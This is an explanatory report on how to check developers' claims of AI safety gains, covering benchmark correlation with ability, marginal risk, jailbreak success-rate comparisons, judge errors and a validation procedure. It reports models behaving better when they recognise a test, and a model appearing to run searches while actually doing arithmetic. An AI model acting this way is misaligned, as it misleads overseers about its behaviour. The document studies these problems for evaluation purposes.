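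This baseline projects over ability instead of time, and it has the same weaknesses as other projected baselines. Assuming a constant percentage decline instead of a straight line would raise the prediction to 6.5 per cent and the reduction from 33 to 39 per cent. The earlier models had also received safety training, so the trend describes what tends to happen as developers build better models, not the effect of ability alone.

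The summaries of the Opus 5 and Astra cards do not compare safety gains with such a trend. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argue that developers should report how closely their safety tests follow ability. Otherwise they can present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. Ren and colleagues measured the relationship in three steps:

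1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single ability score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by ability and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

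When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests correlated closely with ability. Some of their results are shown below, scored so that a positive correlation means more capable models looked safer. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

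| What the safety test measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

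The choice of metric can make a safety score correlate with ability. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.24, while one that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone.

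A high rank correlation doesn't show how much safety improves with ability, because it uses only the order of the scores. A test on which every model scores between 90 and 91 per cent could have a correlation of 1. To calculate a baseline such as the 6 per cent in the example, an analyst also needs the slope of the relationship. Ability may not be what improves safety, either, since companies that can afford the largest models can also afford more safety training.

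Users benefit from fewer harmful replies even if the improvement comes from greater capability. Ren and colleagues partly accept this. If a safety property improves as models become more capable, they suggest that researchers work on problems that won't improve by themselves. But they reject the idea that greater capability improves every aspect of safety, because more capable models also contain more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The previous model is therefore a fair baseline for a claim about what users experience, provided the developer doesn't credit the whole improvement to its safety work or treat it as a fall in overall risk.

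### Later tests of the ability trend

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined 53 models and 56 tests, eight of which they dropped from the main analysis. Their results partly support the 2024 finding. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on ability tests than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with ability was strongly negative. Tests of refusal and over-refusal were exceptions. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and general ability doesn't explain this trade-off.

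One widely used bias test, BBQ, includes a question about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together. A model asked which of them is strong should reply that the question can't be answered. It might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A higher BBQ score may therefore be weak evidence of less bias, yet BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

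The estimated link between safety scores and ability can also depend on which models the researchers include. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied a test in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. The correlation between general knowledge and correctly recognising safe records was 0.85 among the first nine models but fell to 0.16 when they had tested 20, so an ability trend drawn from a handful of models is a weak baseline. The choice of metric also mattered. Among the 20 models, the correlation was 0.71 with a metric that also gave credit for spotting unsafe records.

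*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) assesses separately whether a robot's plan works and whether it avoids danger. Suppose half of a model's workable plans are safe. If the share of plans that work rises from 40 to 80 per cent, the share that are both workable and safe doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, even though the model is no better at avoiding danger. Across 18 models of known size, the study found that larger models produced more safe plans mainly because more of their plans worked. Their awareness of danger improved only about a sixth as fast as their ability to plan.

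Other results are mixed. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general relationship between a model's size and its resistance to attack, and in several families the larger models were easier to attack. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), several research teams have preliminary evidence that more capable agents are more vulnerable or misbehave more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that the direction of the trend depends on the risk and often on the method. A developer therefore can't assume that a trend between ability and safety for one kind of harm holds for another.

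### Marginal risk

For the most dangerous uses of AI, developers may assess a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Anthropic made a similar assessment for Opus 5 but compared it with the company's own models. On chemical and biological weapons, it judged that the new model "does not exceed Mythos 5's CB-relevant risk", and it applied the same protections as for Opus 4.8. Under Anthropic's safety policy, each system card also explains how the new model changes the company's latest overall risk assessment.

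Critics can object that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose 10 per cent of people who attempt some attack would succeed with existing tools, and each of five new models raises this by 2 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 2 points, but after the fifth release 20 per cent succeed, 10 points more than with the original tools.

The argument for using marginal risk is that a release decision affects only the added harm. A developer that withholds the fifth model prevents 2 points of risk, because the other four are already available. This argument is good when the older models belong to other companies or anyone can download them, but weaker when they belong to the same developer, which could restrict them too.

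The method can also leave some harm unattributed to any company. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can use the other's model as its baseline and report no added risk, although together they have raised the risk by 2 points. Comparing ability alone also ignores how many people use each model. A model that is no more dangerous per user than an existing one can still add risk if it has many more users.

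Reporting both baselines would answer much of the objection. The developer could use the marginal figure for its release decision and also track the total change from a fixed starting point. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports partly serve the second purpose, since they assess the overall risk from all of its models rather than the change from the previous one.

### A measured baseline for help in the laboratory

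A model meets Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Judging whether a model does so requires an estimate of what these people could do without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured this baseline in a randomised trial with 153 novices.

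The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working alone on five tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The effect ratio is 0.79, and a value above 1 would mean AI helped. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. One more success in the AI group would have made the two success rates almost equal.

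The control group prevented two opposite mistakes. In one task, growing human cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group that had only the internet. Without the control group, the AI group's result might have looked like proof that AI gives novices a difficult skill. The core tasks were much harder than expected for both groups. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed that 18.8 per cent would succeed at them without AI. Compared with that projected baseline, the AI group's 5.2 per cent would have suggested that AI was a serious hindrance.

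Because so few people finished, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. The researchers therefore also combined the results for all tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by 42 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 26 per cent to a rise of 162 per cent. People with AI also reached 21 of the 22 recorded steps more often than people without it. These results suggest some benefit from AI, but they are weaker evidence than a clear difference in the planned outcome would have been.

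The trial tested models available between June and August 2025, and later models may help novices more. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because novices may also become better at using AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial did not measure what those filters prevent. The control group had no access to AI, but measuring the marginal risk of a new release would require a control group with access to the older models.

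## When two AI safety scores cannot be compared

Testers often summarise an AI model's safety as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals in a test that the model helped with. A judge, either a person or a program, decides whether each reply counts as harmful. If an old model scores 20 per cent and a new one 10 per cent, the new model may be safer, or the testers may have produced the two scores in different ways. Because the old score is the baseline, any difference in method directly changes the effect ratio.

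Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. Suppose 65 per cent of patients survive on a new treatment and 40 per cent on the standard one, but doctors followed the first group for two years and the second for three. Doctors could learn little about the treatments from that gap, however many patients took part. They argue that two attack success rates support a claim about relative safety if it makes sense to compare the quantities the rates estimate and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Using more test prompts reduces chance variation but does not ensure that either condition is met.

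### Counting rules

When testers make several attempts at each harmful goal, they have to decide how many harmful replies make a failure. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a certain request 1 per cent of the time. If testers ask once, the chance of recording a failure is 1 per cent. If they ask 392 times and count any harmful reply as a failure, it is

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98

In a published comparison of two attack methods on one of Meta's Llama 2 models, researchers reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own method and 31 per cent for an older one. But for each goal, they had judged the older method on one reply and their own on the most harmful-looking of 392. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two figures can't show which method is more effective. A developer would make the same mistake by testing an old model with hundreds of attempts and its successor with one.

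The choice of rule also affects how much an attack seems to add to plain requests. An earlier study sent 160 unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model, once each, and the model failed on 31 per cent of them. The best of the 17 attack methods tested on that model reached 88 per cent, with about 50 attempts per goal. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times, with a setting that made the replies unusually varied, the model failed at least once on 83 per cent of the requests. They used a different judge, so the 83 and 88 per cent are only roughly comparable, but most of the best attack's apparent effect could have come from the number of attempts.

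Testers can't convert a score from one rule to the other if they know only the average. Two invented models show why:

| Model | Behaviour on 100 requests | Failures with one attempt each | Failures if any of 49 attempts counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always fails on 20 requests, never on the others | 20% | 20% |
| B | Fails on every request a fifth of the time | 20% | Nearly 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in an experiment with 100 requests. As they made the replies of two Llama 2 models more varied, the failure rate for single replies stayed at about 20 per cent under most settings. The rate of at least one failure in 49 attempts rose, because more requests had a small chance of failure instead of almost none. An update that made a model's answers more varied could therefore look harmless when scored on single replies but dangerous when scored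 on 49 attempts.

Either rule can be reasonable. Counting any failure suits an estimate of the risk from a determined attacker who can keep trying, and counting single replies suits an estimate of what ordinary users will see. But the scores before and after an intervention can be compared only if they use the same rule and the same number of attempts.

### Harmless prompts

A test can also include requests that don't fit what it is meant to measure. The 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy and that answering two clearly would not. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it.

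With such prompts, a model's score improves when it refuses more harmless questions. Comparisons between types of harm are also unreliable, because nobody has checked that the prompts are equally difficult. A model that fails 40 per cent of the prompts about crime and 20 per cent of those about hate speech may have faced easier questions about hate speech.

### Errors by the judge

Judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss some harmful replies and flag some harmless ones. Let a be the true failure rate, meaning the share of replies that really are harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Then

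expected score = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both fail half the time. The judge assesses 80 per cent of each system's replies correctly, yet the expected scores are 46 and 60 per cent. The judge's two rates in the table can be calculated from those figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 76% | 90% |
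| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

If B were a company's old model and A its new one, the company could report a 23 per cent reduction in harmful replies when there had been none. Using the same judge for both models doesn't prevent this, even if its overall accuracy is the same on both.

Judge error can also make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent on both models, and a new filter cuts the true failure rate from 20 to 4 per cent. The expected score falls from 26 to 13.2 per cent, so an 80 per cent reduction looks like a 49 per cent reduction. Even a model that never failed would score 10 per cent. Testers can correct the scores if they measure the judge's error rates.

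There is evidence that judges treat models differently. Among the cases that Chouldechova and colleagues collected, one research team found that its judges often misclassified a distinctive safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. The team's rule-based judge gave failure rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 per cent, reversing the order.

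Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured how much such choices matter. In their tool, SimpleAudit, one language model questions the model under test and another judges the conversation. They ran many combinations of models on eight Norwegian scenarios and estimated how much of the variation in scores each role explained, after allowing for the other two. The share was 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the questioner and 0.25 for the judge. (Such shares need not add up to 1.) With a leading commercial model as the reference, the smallest judge rated 44 per cent of severe failures as minor or as passes, compared with about 10 per cent for the larger local judges.

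Gautam and colleagues therefore treat any change of scenario, questioner, judge or settings as a new instrument, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. They are more optimistic than Chouldechova and colleagues about comparing two models under one judge, because a judge that is generally harsh will mark both models down, and much of the error will cancel. The error does not cancel when the judge misreads one model's style, as happened with Claude 2.1.

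### Prompts that an earlier run failed

Suppose a developer runs a model on 1,000 prompts. A judge flags each reply as a failure with probability 0.8 on 100 difficult prompts and 0.1 on the other 900. The developer saves the flagged prompts as a test, then runs the same model on them again.

| Prompts | Number | Flagged in the first run | Flagged again in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 100 | 80 | 64 |
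| Ordinary | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 | 73 |

The failure rate on the saved prompts falls from 100 to 43 per cent without any intervention because of regression to the mean, as at the speed camera sites. More than half of the 170 prompts were ordinary ones that the model happened to fail. If the developer had repeated all 1,000 prompts, the judge would again have flagged about 170, including 97 that passed the first time.

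Saving only the prompts that the model fails twice reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. About 73 prompts would qualify, and the model would fail about 71 per cent of them on a third run. A better baseline is a fresh run of the old model on the 170 saved prompts, of which it would be expected to fail about 73. If a new model fails 51 of the 170, it has reduced failures by about 30 per cent, not the 70 per cent calculated from the original 170 failures.

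Prompts chosen because the old model handled them badly favour its successor even in a fresh run, as in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system cards also include Challenging Prompts, a set of requests from real use that led earlier models to misbehave. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe selected prompts of this kind as a deliberately distorted sample of what a model might face.

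They then tested whether scores on Challenging Prompts could predict changes in real use. For each type of prohibited content, they compared the scores of successive GPT-5 models and checked whether ChatGPT's failure rate later moved in the same direction. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the scores predicted the direction correctly 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. That percentage could come from as few as 13 comparisons, so it is imprecise. Williams and colleagues still consider difficult prompts essential for finding rare and severe failures, which a random sample of conversations would probably miss.

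### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in testing than it is in use. It can also appear to improve just by recognising more tests.

Suppose two models both misbehave in 2 per cent of the tests they recognise and 20 per cent of those they don't. The old model recognises a fifth of the tests and the new one recognises four-fifths. Their scores are

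old: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%

new: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

The developer could report a fall of 66 per cent, although both models misbehave 20 per cent of the time in situations they don't identify as tests. The comparison can also be unfair when the models before and after training recognise tests equally often. If both recognised every test, and training cut misbehaviour in those tests from 2 to 0.2 per cent, the score would fall by 90 per cent whether or not behaviour in use had changed.

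The problem is especially serious for training against covert misbehaviour, because the tests are supposed to show what a model does when it thinks nobody is checking. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published a study of such training. Williams and colleagues later ran the study's tests on GPT-5.2, along with others that measured cheating on tasks and ability. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts and classified each as a test or a real conversation. In every group of tests, they labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations.

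Those percentages show that the tests are easy to recognise, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but not that GPT-5.2 recognised them while answering. Its written reasoning gives more direct evidence. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2 per cent of cases in one group of misbehaviour tests and 26.8 per cent in the other, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would score or oversee it in 62 to 76 per cent of test cases, compared with 0.12 per cent of real conversations. These results are for a later model, so they can't show how much recognition contributed to any improvement in the 2025 study, but they make it hard to accept a lower score on such tests as direct evidence of better behaviour in use.

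Experiments that change only the wording around a request can show whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that telling models that a request was a safety test made them refuse more harmful prompts, in all four models and six languages studied. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 200 harmful prompts to 35 openly available models. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the prompts, but with only 13.2 per cent when the prompt added that a grader would assess the reply.

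However, compliance fell even further, to 12.2 per cent, when the prompt said the situation was real. Some of the extra caution may therefore be a response to any wording that makes a request sound serious. The averages also hide large differences. One of these two additions cut compliance by 44 percentage points in one model, and describing the situation as hypothetical raised it by 30 points in another. The choice of judge also mattered. Across 140 combinations of model and wording, Nayan and colleagues found 21 significant effects with a language model as judge but only one with a judge that searched for keywords.

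Awareness can also make a model look less safe. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes between models that think they are being tested for safety and models that think they are being tested for ability, and finds opposite effects on behaviour. A model that thinks the test is about ability is more likely to comply with a harmful request. The overall rate of awareness could therefore fall while the part that affects safety scores stays the same. A developer that reports only the overall rate before and after training hasn't ruled out awareness as the cause of an improvement.

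### Predicting behaviour in use

Williams and colleagues propose a test that is much harder for a model to recognise. They take real conversations with the current model, remove its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. A judge then estimates how often the new model misbehaves. Because the requests are real, the model's awareness of being tested stays low. All three measures of this awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

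This method also comes close to a fair comparison between two models, because both answer the same users at the same point in a conversation. On the same comparisons, Challenging Prompts gave the right direction 54 per cent of the time and the simulation 92 per cent. The full study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 types of misbehaviour.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than a simpler baseline, which assumed that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation beat this baseline mainly where rates changed a lot. Its largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest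 errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real service. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating the replies through a different software pipeline, a problem they say they have since fixed.

The same GPT-5 judge scored the simulated and the real conversations. An accurate prediction therefore shows that the simulation reproduces what the judge flags in real use, but any type of failure that the judge misses would be missing from both sets of scores. The study also left out business customers and software developers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, so its results may not apply to them.

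Even counts from real use are an unreliable baseline. For a typical type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions and other settings. A company that compared a new model's first week with its predecessor's last week could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the new model.

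Ordinary samples are too small to detect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from APIsec Research Labs, Kaur (2026) calculates how likely a perfect score on a test of 520 prompts is at different true failure rates. A perfect score is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5 per cent as at 1 per cent, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent. Two models with perfect scores could therefore differ greatly in how often they fail in rare but dangerous ways.

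### Reused tests

If a developer trains the newer version of a model on a test's prompts, the test is no longer useful for comparing that version with the older one. Chouldechova and colleagues give this as an example of scores that can't be compared even though testers followed the same procedure both times.

Developers can inflate a gain by using the test to choose among several versions of a model, even if they never train on it. Suppose a company trains ten versions, each of which would fail 6 per cent of the time in the long run, and tests them on the same 50 requests. On average, a version will fail three requests, but the best of the ten will, by chance, fail fewer than one on average, a failure rate of about 1.5 per cent. If the company releases that version and reports its score, it understates the failure rate by about three-quarters, because the same version would be expected to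 fail three of 50 new requests.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a problem of this kind in *ReSI*. ReSI is an automated system that repeatedly attacks a model, tries various ways of training it to resist, and keeps the best result. Its final tests include H-CoT, a set of 50 requests. According to an appendix, H-CoT and the smaller samples used to check for excessive refusals and instruction-following overlapped with the final tests and "informed selection", and these results are not independent evidence.

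One of the four models, a version of Qwen, shows the effect. In the last round of training, the researchers chose between a version that failed 4 per cent of the H-CoT requests (two failures) and one that failed 8 per cent (four failures). They kept the first, which also did slightly better on another test, and reported Qwen's final H-CoT score as 4 per cent. The original model had failed 72 per cent, so selection can explain very little of the improvement. But 4 per cent probably underestimates how often the trained model would fail on new requests of the same type.

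The paper's main result is less exposed to this bias because it comes from the X-Teaming test, which the researchers do not list among the tests that guided selection. The average attack success rate on X-Teaming across the four models fell from 86 to 31 per cent. However, the researchers used the same GPT-4o judge to pick out successful attacks for training and to score the final tests. Some of the training also rewarded models for low scores on the judge's five-point harm scale, so the models may have learned partly to avoid what this judge flags. The final tests counted only replies with the top score of 5 as failures, although a score of 4, under the judge's instructions, means that the reply contains explicitly prohibited content.

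## How to validate a claimed safety gain

Suppose a developer announces that new safety training has cut its chatbot's failure rate on a test from 100 to 26 per cent. The test consists of 170 prompts that the developer saved because the old model failed them, as in the 1,000-prompt example in the previous section. A reviewer could check the claim in eight steps, each removing a different kind of false gain.

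| Step | False gain it removes | Gain in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the quantity and baseline in advance | A comparison chosen because it looks good | 74 points, as claimed |
| 2. Run both models together on the same fresh prompts | Regression to the mean, changes in the test | 17 points |
| 3. Repeat the training from several random starts | A lucky training run | 17 points |
| 4. Train a control version on neutral data | Changes that any further training would cause | 11 points |
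| 5. Check the judge separately on each model | Differences in the judge's mistakes | 13 points |
| 6. Report the paired difference with an interval | Chance differences | 13 points, roughly 1 to 25 |
| 7. Test for lost usefulness | Safety gained by refusing harmless requests | 13 points, at a cost |
| 8. Have outsiders repeat the work | Mistakes the developer has not noticed | Depends on what they find |

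### State the quantity and the baseline

Before it sees any results, the developer should write down what it will measure and what it will compare the results with. For an attack success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues would have the developer specify which replies count as harmful, which population of requests the prompts represent, the conditions of the attack, and how testers combine the results of repeated attempts. A definition can be precise and still be useless, as in their deliberately absurd example of counting a reply as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

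Writing down the baseline for the invented claim would have exposed the problem, because the old model's failure rate on prompts it had already failed had to be 100 per cent.

Choosing the measure of risk in advance also matters because reasonable measures can disagree. Gautam and colleagues compared two models, Borealis and Gemma 3, for use in Norwegian public services. Which one was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk, so an agency that chose its measure after seeing the results might have been able to justify buying either.

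Testers should also confirm that their test can detect a known difference. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with altered copies that no longer refused harmful requests. With the more reliable judges and questioners, a random run of the ordinary model scored as safer than a random run of its altered copy at least 89 per cent of the time. Testers have little reason to trust a test that fails this check to detect smaller differences.

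### Run the models side by side

When the reviewer reruns the old model on the 170 prompts, it fails 73 of them, or 43 per cent. The new model fails 44, or 26 per cent, so the gain is 17 points. The other 57 points of the claimed 74-point gain were regression to the mean.

Both models should run in the same period, with the same settings, judge and number of attempts. AI testers can give identical prompts to two models, or to one model under two conditions, so they can measure the counterfactual instead of projecting it. Road engineers can't do this, because they can't observe one junction over the same three years with and without a camera. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses such experiments to find out why models behave as they do. One model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when two names in the code were different.

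Even after the rerun, the saved prompts are biased toward the new model, so fresh prompts from the same source would give a fairer comparison. The gain in percentage points would probably also be smaller, since the old model fails on fewer of the fresh prompts.

One run of each model may not be enough. In the Norwegian test, the score from a single run of an ordinary model differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, on a 100-point scale. The average of nine runs differed by only 0.9 points, but those nine runs were among the ten, so the two averages were bound to be close. If the runs were independent, this much variation implies that the average of ten new runs would typically differ from the long-run score by about 3 points, which is a large error when two models differ by only 5.

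### Repeat the training and add a control version

Training also involves chance, such as the order in which a model sees its training data. A developer that trains only one version can't tell whether a good result came from its method or from chance. It should train several versions from different random starts and report their average. Suppose the new versions in the example also average 26 per cent, so the gain is still 17 points.

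Next, the developer measures what training without safety content would have done. They train the old model for just as long, with the same settings, on neutral data such as questions about cooking or geography. This control version fails 37 per cent of the saved prompts, so the safety data accounts for 11 of the 17 points.

The other 6 points could have two causes. Further training may have made the model more cautious in general. It may also have changed which prompts the model fails. Because the developer picked prompts that the old model had failed, some of the control version's failures will now be on prompts outside the test, even if it is no safer overall. The same happens to the safety-trained version, so comparing the two removes this effect.

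The 17-point figure is still the right one for a customer deciding whether to upgrade, since the customer benefits from all the training, but a developer deciding whether to use the safety data again needs the 11-point figure.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading a model's internal activity, all of which had helped investigators in earlier tests. An AI agent used each tool to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour, but it did no better than an agent that saw only the conversation. Without this control, readers might have credited the tools for predictions that an agent could make from the conversation alone.

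### Correct for the judge's errors

The previous section gave a formula for the score to expect from an imperfect judge. Rearranging it gives an estimate of the true failure rate:

true failure rate = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose people check a sample of replies and find that the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05 on both models. Then

control version: (0.37 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 37.6%

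new model: (0.26 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 24.7%

The gain rises to about 13 points. When the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the correction divides the difference by 0.85.

The correction can also shrink a gain. If the new model's harmful replies are subtler and the judge catches only 75 per cent of them, the new model's true failure rate is 0.21 / 0.75, or 28 per cent, and the gain is just under 10 points. People should therefore check the judge on each model separately and read some of the replies it passed, because those include the harmful ones it missed.

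If the check covers only 50 harmful replies from the control version, an estimated true positive rate of 0.9 could easily be wrong by 0.08 in either direction. The control version's true failure rate could then be anywhere from 34 to 42 per cent.

### Report the difference with an interval

If the two models had answered different sets of 170 prompts, the standard error of the difference between 37 and 26 per cent would be

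√(0.37 × 0.63 / 170 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 170) = 0.05

The standard error is 5 points, so the 95 per cent interval extends about 10 points either side of 11. Dividing by 0.85 to correct for the judge's errors gives 13 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 25. This calculation assumes the judge's error rates are known exactly.

Both models actually answered the same prompts, and a paired analysis can use this. Suppose 34 prompts defeat both models, 29 defeat only the control version and 10 defeat only the new model. The standard error is then

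√(39 − 19² / 170) / 170 = 0.036

where 39 is the number of prompts on which the models differ and 19 is the control version's excess of failures. After the same correction for the judge, the interval narrows to about 5 to 21 points.

Neither interval accounts for random variation between training runs. If the true failure rate varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, comparing one new version with one control version widens the unpaired interval to about −3 to 29. Training five of each narrows it to about 0 to 26.

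Gautam and colleagues recommend reporting the scores, the difference between models, the rate of severe failures, the uncertainty, and the judge and questioner used, rather than reducing such results to a ranking.

### Test usefulness and invite outsiders

A model that refused every request would pass almost any test for harmful replies. The reviewer therefore also sends 500 harmless requests to each model. The control version refuses 4 per cent of them and the new model 9 per cent.

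A 5-point rise in refusals of harmless requests can matter more than a 13-point drop in harmful replies. If users send 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, the new model refuses 50 more harmless requests while preventing an average of 0.13 harmful replies. That is nearly 400 unnecessary refusals for each harmful reply prevented, which may be worth accepting if the reply would have explained how to make a working explosive, but not if it would have been a rude poem.

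Finally, outsiders should repeat the work with the developer's prompts, settings and judge instructions, and ideally with some prompts of their own. They rarely have access to real conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether public conversations could be a substitute.

Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had three GPT-5 models write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations. In 64 per cent of comparisons, the results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in real use, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The estimated rates of misbehaviour were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used OpenAI's own recent conversations. Outsiders can therefore check a claimed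 safety gain roughly, but not precisely enough to confirm a gain of a few per cent.

### From tests to use

A developer can make the same comparison in real use by choosing at random which users get the new model first. It should assign users rather than conversations, because otherwise a user who is refused by one model could start a new conversation and get the other. Suppose the old model causes 2 harmful events per 100,000 conversations and the new one halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the developer would need about 2.4 million conversations in each group, with about 47 harmful events expected from the old model and half as many from the new one.

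A staged release limits the damage from a bad model by starting with perhaps 1 per cent of users and expanding if nothing goes wrong. Comparing early users with the rest is fair only if the developer picks the early users at random, because volunteers may be more experienced or more inclined to experiment. The baseline should come from people still using the old model in the same weeks, so that a news event or a school holiday affects both groups.

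Developers also need to report usage, because incident counts alone don't give a rate. Suppose a company records 40 incidents in one quarter and 60 in the next, after releasing a new model. If conversations doubled from 20 million to 40 million, the rate fell from 2 to 1.5 per million, but if they stayed at 20 million, it rose to 3 per million. A reader who has only the two counts can't tell which happened.

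The choice of unit matters too, especially for AI agents, which may make hundreds of calls to software tools in one task. An agent that causes harm in 2 per cent of tasks, with 200 calls per task, causes harm in 0.01 per cent of calls. If its successor makes twice as many calls to do the same work, the rate per call halves without any improvement for users.

Another check is to record a prediction before release and score it afterwards. OpenAI describes doing this with its simulated conversations, by repeating the same measurements on real traffic once a model is in use. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance:

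- The simulation would predict rates of misbehaviour better than assuming no change from the previous model. The results did not support this (p = 0.66).
- It would predict them better than a method based on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. The results supported this, but only narrowly (p = 0.047).
- No new type of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations. Their audit found none.

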